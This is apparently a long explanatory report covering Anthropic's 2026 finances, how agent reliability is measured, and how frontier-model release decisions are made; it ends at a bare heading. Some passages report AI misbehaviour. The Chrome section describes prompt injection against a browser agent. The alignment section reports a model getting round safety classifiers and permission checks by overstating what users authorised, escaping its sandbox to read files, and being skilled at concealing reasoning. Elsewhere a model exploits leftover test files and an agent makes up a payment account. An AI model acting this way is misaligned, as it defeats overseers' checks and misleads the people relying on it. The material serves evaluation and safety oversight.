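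About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments comes from agreements that include a right to terminate or depend on conditions not yet met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Without those agreements, the total is about $682 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts with no fixed dollar amount, which the $895.4 billion excludes. Adding these contracts to the $895.4 billion could bring the total above $1 trillion.

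Anthropic's firm commitment under one of its deals with SpaceX is much smaller than the headline figure. According to SpaceX's share filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, which would total nearly $45 billion over three years. But either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is bound to pay for only about three months at any time, or $3.75 billion. SpaceX, which develops competing models, can also take the capacity back with the same notice.

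Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of this money in the 12 months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

### Customers who can leave

Some of Anthropic's long-term contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning that the company has to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Many of its customers, however, can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. If demand fell, Anthropic's revenue would drop within weeks, but many of its bills would stay the same for years. Missing some payments could also put it in default on other agreements, according to Franzen.

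Slower growth alone would not cause a crisis right away, because Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But the company needs to keep growing. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $288 billion by the end of 2030, $159 billion less than the commitments due by then. Even before salaries, that shortfall would exceed all of Anthropic's reserves.

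This example is deliberately gloomy. Revenue was still growing by nearly half in a quarter, and Anthropic could cancel some of the contracts or raise more money. A more useful figure is roughly $180 billion a year, the revenue Anthropic would need to keep the third quarter's ratio of $1.72 for every dollar of compute, with commitments averaging about $105 billion a year until 2030. That is more than two and a half times the third-quarter pace. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, also thinks annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He says Anthropic can easily pay if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its coding tools and other products is close to saturation.

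Customers are free to leave, but so far they have mostly bought more. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much. More than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. But these figures come from a period when businesses were using AI agents for the first time, and we can't tell from them what the same customers will do if another lab has the better model next year.

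Anthropic has tried to reduce the risk with minimum-spend contracts. A customer gets a discount on token prices in return for promising to spend at least a fixed amount over several years, with no right to cancel. For example, a bank that expects to spend $10 million a year might promise at least $8 million a year for three years. If it moved all its work to a competitor after the first year, it would still owe Anthropic $16 million. The discount compensates the bank for the risk that another lab may have the best model in two years.

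These contracts narrow the gap only a little. At the end of June 2026, according to Kahn, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations, which are business that customers have signed up for but the company has yet to deliver. That was less than three months of revenue at the second-quarter rate, and about 15% of the $69.8 billion in commitments due in the year from October. Discounts and lower prices on new models took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%, assuming that customers had bought just as much at the higher prices.

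### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI lost far more on its operations in 2025 than Anthropic did in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI did not publish the accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained them, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, while Anthropic spent about $1.04 in the first nine months of 2026.

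The comparison is unfair to OpenAI, though, because it covers different periods. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about $2.84 for every dollar of revenue, slightly worse than OpenAI's ratio for the whole year. A year later, Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as large, while its costs were only about five times as large. OpenAI's results for 2026 may show a similar improvement. Investors will probably see those results in detail when OpenAI lists its own shares, which Parekh expects next year.

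OpenAI also depended heavily on one supplier in 2025, its investor Microsoft, which received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent that year. Anthropic has split its cloud commitments among Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies, so it is less exposed to any one of them.

### The November share listing

Anthropic had been relying on private investors to cover the costs that its sales did not. In May 2026, it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). In November it turned to the stock market. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, sets out an offering of 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. Anthropic is selling about 801 million of them, and existing holders are selling the rest. The founders keep a majority of the ordinary votes.

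At the midpoint of that price range, the company would receive about $59 billion before fees. That would cover roughly ten months of the payments it must make in the year starting October 2026.

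## Measuring behaviour that varies from one run to the next

Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice, so they will stay only if Claude keeps doing their work well. Trying a task once is not enough to predict this, because Claude's output varies, and a tool that works for one employee may fail when a colleague words the request differently. Labs that want to sell a model and customers who want to rely on it have to estimate how often it fails and how bad the failures are.

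### Where the variation comes from

A model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which should eliminate sampling, the most familiar source of variation. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that they got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

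The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model's calculations contain many sums like this. To save time, a server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds the numbers. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The differences are usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher.

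The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. The new method was slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests instead of 26. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, have built on this method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Repeatable answers make faults easier to trace, but they are not more accurate.

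Customers also word the same request in different ways, such as "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan". Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had a model write five paraphrases of each test task, and many of the agents were less successful with the new wording. Most of the same agents coped well when the researchers made their tools fail or changed the format of their data, though these changes might seem harder to handle.

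### Many steps and many tries

Longer tasks make all of this worse. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, that chance is about 0.37, so the agent would make a mistake in nearly two thirds of its 100-step tasks. If it made only one mistake in 1,000 steps, it would complete about 90% of those tasks without a mistake. A small improvement per step can therefore let a lab sell the agent for much longer tasks.

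Real steps are not independent, and the formula can err in either direction. It underestimates the agent's chance of success when the agent can notice a mistake and undo it, as a coding agent often can by running the program. It overestimates that chance if the 99% was measured on short tasks and the agent gets worse as the record of its earlier steps grows.

If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each independent try, its chance of succeeding at least once in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and its chance of succeeding every time is pᵏ. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding on all three of three tries.

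| Success rate per try | At least once in 3 tries | All of 3 tries | All of 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 98.4% | 42.2% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% | 90.4% |

The "at least once" figure is useful only if someone can recognise the good result. A programmer can ask for three versions of a program and keep the one that passes its tests, though they also pay for the failed versions. An airline whose agent issues refunds needs the agent to be right every time.

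These formulas also assume that p is the same for every task, but an average score can hide differences between tasks. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has the same average score as one that always succeeds on three quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest. Only the first agent benefits from a second try. The other is much easier to manage, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give them to a person.

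### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs an agent n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%, and 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%.

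In a product that people use a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, a lab would need about three million trials without a failure. If each trial cost 70 cents, as in Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session, the test would cost about $2.1 million, and a single failure would leave the lab unable to rule out a higher rate.

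Even that calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what customers will do. If a tester runs 50 tasks 20 times each, and the agent always fails on 4% of customers' tasks, there is about a 13% chance that the 1,000 trials include none of those tasks. More runs of the same 50 tasks would not reveal the problem. Trials can also affect each other. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by looking at files left over from earlier trials.

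Failures in real use tend to come in groups. If a large supplier changes its invoice layout, thousands of invoices may go wrong on the same day, even if the yearly average stays within the bound. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also points out that most failures by agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, so a customer needs to know about the worst ones as well as the total.

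### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents had become more reliable as they became more capable. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

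Each agent tried every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported that setting. The researchers measured consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36 and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The researchers also tested the paraphrases, added technical faults, and asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded.

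The agents' accuracy rose much faster than their overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. The computing an agent used on the same task also varied a lot, which makes budgeting harder.

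Newer models did improve in other respects. Their stated confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer of the rules set for them, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. But on GAIA, they were no better at giving their correct answers higher confidence than their wrong ones. A company would need models that can do this if it wanted people to check only the doubtful cases.

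By this measure, reliability had not kept pace with capability by mid-2026. But the measure leaves out some of what customers care about. An agent that used to solve the same 60% of tasks every time and now solves the same 90% is no more consistent, but it fails a quarter as often. Part of the score also depends on whether an agent takes the same steps in the same order, which matters to an auditor but not much to a passenger waiting for a refund. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and the newest models it tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

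Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent needs to be more reliable the less people supervise it. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable working alone. This helps explain why coding assistants sold so well while they still made many mistakes.

### The Chrome pilot

Some failures appear only when someone tries to cause them. One example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to make an agent act against its user's wishes. Anthropic was worried about this when, in August 2025, it began a trial of a browser extension that let Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms for its user. It limited the trial to 1,000 Max plan subscribers, advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites, and had Claude ask before risky actions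 such as making a purchase.

Anthropic had already tested the extension with 123 attack cases based on 29 scenarios. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, in autonomous mode, where Claude acted without asking for approval, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new defences and 11.2% with them. The software developer Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product without complete protection could be a good idea. That is a fair judgement of the autonomous mode, though Anthropic did not recommend using it.

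In November 2025 Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and in 2026 to every paid plan. It published new attack results along the way:

| Test | Model | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Automated attacker, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (safeguards from November 2025) |
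| Harder test, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

The drop from 11.2% to 1.4% cannot be read as a simple trend, because the tests were different. The November test used an automated attacker that got 100 attempts in each situation. Anthropic also ran that test on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The new safeguards cut successful attacks on it from 13.8% to 2.0%, while the old safeguards cut them only to 10.7%. This is better evidence that the safeguards had improved, because the model and the attacker stayed the same. Anthropic later reported a rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 on internal tests.

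By the general release, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against its newest models, even without the added safeguards. Anthropic retired that test and had professional security testers supply stronger attacks. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, 16.7% of these succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025. The model had resisted 98.6% of the original test's attacks that month, but was much weaker against attacks the test had not included. None of the new attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with the latest safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in cases that Anthropic rated low-severity.

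A rate of 0.3% is hard to turn into a number of victims because users' risks may not be independent. If they were, an attack that reached 100,000 users would harm about 300 of them. But an attack that works on one user may well work on most of the others, and attackers will use the attacks that work. Anthropic also relaxed human supervision in response to the better results. In the finished product, Claude can approve its own actions if a separate model judges them safe and in line with the user's request, although users can turn this off.

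### Project Vend

The Chrome tests measured one known danger, while in Project Vend Anthropic gave Claude an ordinary job for weeks at a time to see what would go wrong. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, and people from Andon Labs restocked the shop.

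The shop lost money. When an employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said it would keep the request in mind. Claude also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid and let staff talk it into discounts. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On April 1, it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When people pointed out that it had no body, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff. Anthropic could not explain what had set this off, but thought better tools and instructions would fix many of the other mistakes.

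In the next phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave them better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also opened shops in New York and London. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was to make Claude follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions in the same period, the results do not show how much each contributed.

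Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive tripled refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied. Anthropic suspected that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same blind spots. When an engineer proposed a contract for onions at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law forbids such deals. Two independent checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss only 1%, but two copies of one model may miss nearly the same 10%.

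Anthropic's staff lost interest in tricking the shopkeeper, so the company let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try versions of the agent from both phases. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists talked the agent into giving away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. A shop that made money from colleagues who had stopped trying to trick it could still fail with new customers who were determined to do so.

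Andon Labs has since opened a larger shop in San Francisco, separate from Project Vend, with an AI manager called Luna. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy Luna had written. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money fast by September 2026.

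Neither shop gives a failure rate that another business could use, because each is in effect a single long trial. The shops are better at revealing problems that few people would think to test for, such as the one involving onion futures.

### Why benchmark scores mislead buyers

Most buyers cannot test a model by having it run a shop for months, so they look at published benchmark scores, which are separate from the labs' tests for dangerous capabilities. A score depends on much more than the model, including the hardware on which the test runs. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest. Some agents failed under the strict limits because the computer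 ran out of memory while they were installing software. Anthropic advises buyers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the test conditions are known to match.

Marking errors can affect a score far more than variation between runs. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found problems, including that the marking program rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive agent set-up, its score rose to 95%.

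Scores also depend on which questions happen to be chosen, the subject of Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024). If an agent would succeed at 80% of all tasks of a given kind, its score on a random 26 of them could easily be 15 points too high or too low. With 165 tasks, the margin is still about 6 points. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* adds that the ranking of agents can change with the mix of easy and hard tasks and with the choice of judge.

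Even a perfectly run benchmark measures performance on tasks other than the user's own. The code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests consisted of short coding tasks, and the model had improved on longer ones. Qodo had to build new tests before it could see the improvement.

### How customers build their own tests

Anthropic advises companies to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on failures they have seen. For the invoice tool described earlier, the owner might collect 50 invoices that have caused trouble, such as smudged scans and bills with two totals. Two bookkeepers should independently agree on the right answer to each. If they cannot, the instructions are unclear, and a wrong answer may not be the model's fault. Some of the invoices should have nothing left to pay, because a test of only unpaid bills would favour a tool that always finds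 an amount due.

An ordinary program can check the dates and amounts. If the tool also writes to suppliers about errors, a second model can grade the letters for clarity and politeness, but people need to compare some of those grades with their own. Anthropic recommends judging the result rather than the steps, since agents often find valid methods that the tester did not expect. The owner should run each invoice several times, starting afresh each time, and read the records of the failures, because some will turn out to be faults in the test.

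Fifty invoices are enough to find big problems, but not to establish that the tool is right 99.5% of the time. Even if it read all fifty correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n rule. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.5%, the owner would need the tool to read about 600 different invoices without a mistake. Those invoices would have to be chosen at random from the company's normal work, not from its list of troublesome ones. A company that processes 10,000 a month could have bookkeepers check a random 600 after the tool starts work, and keep checking a smaller sample as suppliers and layouts change.

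Tasks that the tool has learned to handle remain useful as regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that used to work. They also make it quicker to judge a new model. Anthropic says companies with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while those without them need weeks of testing. Anthropic has a commercial interest in quick upgrades because new models bring in most of its revenue, but customers can use the same tests to try a competitor's model just as quickly.

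## Deciding whether a model may be released

Before customers can judge whether a model is good enough for work such as processing invoices, the lab has to find out whether it is dangerously capable at tasks such as designing a biological weapon. The lab also has to find out whether the model might do serious damage that nobody asked for. The lab chooses most of these tests, interprets the results and makes the final decision on release, and it can lose sales for every week it spends testing.

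On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with the same weights. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted customers. According to the *System Card* (2026) published with them, Anthropic ran its tests for catastrophic risks on Mythos, which shows what the model can do without Fable's extra safeguards.

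### Four thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets four thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

| Threshold | What a model at the threshold could do | Anthropic's finding for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one | Treated as reached; risk low with safeguards |
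| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need | Not reached |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Use its access to sensitive systems for sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Applies; risk low |
| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Not reached |

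Anthropic tests separately for hacking ability, which is not on the list. It found that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest hacking ability of any model it had released.

A model that reaches a threshold can still go on sale. Earlier versions of the policy listed the protections such a model had to have, while version 3 calls for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid", but it concedes that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument. Version 3 also dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to hold back, and it separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the policy's central principle is trust, because the company can change it at any time.

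### Testing for weapons

Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, then bases its decision on the version it plans to release and the trend across earlier versions. For some tests it uses a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses would do badly in a virology test even if it could answer the questions, and a determined attacker might find a way around the refusals.

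Specialists worked with Mythos 5.1 on scenarios for a catastrophic attack and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that few experts could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

In another exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired biologists with experts in using language models. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist expertise.

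That result seems uncomfortably close to the second threshold, which is about replacing rare experts. Anthropic decided that the model fell short because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The exercise doesn't contradict that decision, because a microbiologist with a doctorate already knows a lot, and an ordinary plant pathologist is not one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the policy refers to.

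The automated tests were less useful for this decision. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on virology questions with images, where human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic had already assumed that its models could help with known weapons, so high scores had little effect on the decision. It plans to drop another test because it doubts that designs that score well would work in a laboratory.

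Anthropic released the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as a single model in two configurations. In a similar exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic again found that the model had not reached the second threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but called such assessments "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have changed the decision.

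Anthropic stopped using tests with preset pass marks in October 2024, arguing that they could miss new dangers or be far too cautious. That is a good reason to keep changing the tests, but a weaker one for not stating before each round what result would count as reaching the threshold.

### Looking for unwanted behaviour

The alignment assessment covers what a model does without being asked. Anthropic runs an automated audit of the model's behaviour, monitors how its staff use the model and examines the model's internal workings.

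Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found that the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it was running, to read files outside it.

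Anthropic found no sabotage or long-term deception by Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the most capable Anthropic had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. These abilities could help a model hide deception, so the failure to find any is less reassuring.

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, contains the full written argument. On misalignment, meaning behaviour or goals that conflict with what the developers intended, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit the damage from milder kinds. If the severe kind did exist, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its controls would prevent a catastrophe, so the case depends heavily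 on the severe kind being absent. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### How long outside testers get

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Mythos 5.1 through an API for 10 business days before the model was released. It could see the model's reasoning, and Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran only a few tests of its own and based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic did not pay for the work. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

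Ten working days is enough to run existing tests but not to develop many new ones, which the newest models need. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't find the limit of the model's abilities, and said it would have to develop more hard tasks to find it. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because progress seemed to be on trend and partly because of evidence from Anthropic.

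Outside testers may also test an earlier version than the one released. METR wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, after testing what it later called "Model 3 Early". It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Testing early gives a lab time to act on the findings, but it can miss changes made in the last weeks of training.

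### Who signs, and what the public sees

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approves release decisions that depend on these risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive also approve each risk report and decide whether its reasoning justifies going ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect most of its board. The policy requires approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too.

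Anthropic publishes a system card with every release and a risk report covering all its models every three to six months. Each system card explains how the new model changes the conclusions of the latest risk report. The August report was 186 pages long and described the situation as of July 15. It also covered two models that Anthropic used only internally, one of them "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

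Anthropic publishes the risk report with some passages removed. It must disclose that it made each cut, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic must also get an outside review if the cuts are important and the report covers a model that has reached the automated research threshold. The trust can ask for an outside review at any time and must approve the reviewers. An outside reviewer can criticise the report publicly but cannot stop a release.

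### Other labs' rules and the law

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The lower of the framework's two levels, "High", is for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and these need adequate safeguards before release. Models rated "Critical" could open up new routes and need safeguards during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

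OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it rated the model's cyber capability "Critical". Under the 2025 rules, only strong safeguards could justify the release, because the rating means that the model would be dangerous without them. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument about biological weapons, but treats the capability as possible rather than established.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, harmful manipulation, AI research and some kinds of misalignment. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a written safety case before its public launch. Google also extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

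Some of these steps are now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to:

- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and any outside evaluators' part in it;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger;
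- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A developer that follows the accompanying Code of Practice also sends the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time the model goes on the market. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for both sets of rules. Neither law requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before launching a model, so the company makes the final decision.

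### A threshold met in advance

In November 2026, Anthropic appeared to give two answers about whether it had reached its threshold for automated research. On November 9, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in an amendment to its share filing, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold.

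A model can reach the AI research threshold in Anthropic's policy in two ways. The first is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to help double the pace of AI progress, compared with both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. The doubling counts only if AI's contribution to research, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for much of it, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

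Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, a ninefold gain in all. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a lab that made that gain in one year would have doubled its pace. Doubling the researchers' output might not be enough, because twice the work may not bring twice the progress.

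Anthropic used to rely more on direct tests of what a model could do. By February 2026, most of those tests were too easy for its models, and the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR had found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. The pace of progress is a better measure in one way, because it shows how AI affects research as a whole, but a lab can measure it only after the research that caused the progress is finished.

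The measured acceleration was already close to the threshold. In the August risk report, Anthropic put it at less than a factor of 2. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. With the policy's example numbers, that would mean a gain of about 76 times in a year, compared with 81 times at a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

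Both of Anthropic's November statements can be true because a doubling counts under the policy whether the company observes it or expects it. If progress had been running at 1.9 times the normal pace and Anthropic expected 2.2 times over the following year, Mythos 5.2 would not have produced a doubling, but Anthropic would still have met the threshold. In the filing, the company said its decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

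Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have found that the threshold applied to Mythos 5.2. He points to METR's estimate, published days before the release, that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. With that much uncertainty, a best estimate just under 2 is weak evidence that the pace has not doubled. The system card was at best incomplete, since it gave a more comforting picture than investors got a day later. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

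Anthropic does not have to stop developing or releasing models now that it has met the threshold. It plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic alignment assessments and risk reports with outside review. In October it completed another planned measure, an internal system that finds ways round its safeguards better than the outside researchers it pays to look for them, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Its recommendations for the industry go further and include security that could prevent theft by the most capable states, but Anthropic does not promise to follow them on its own.

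The policy does require a delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. It must also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. The first rule is unlikely to apply while OpenAI's models are so competitive. The second depends on strong evidence about what other companies do in private, which Anthropic may not have.

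The rule on outside review also has a gap, because it applies to risk reports covering a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has said that the company crossed it because of future models, and that Mythos 5.2 did not. Read strictly, the rule would not require a review until a risk report covered one of those future models, though Anthropic's plans for the threshold include a review anyway.

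### Evaluators inside the labs

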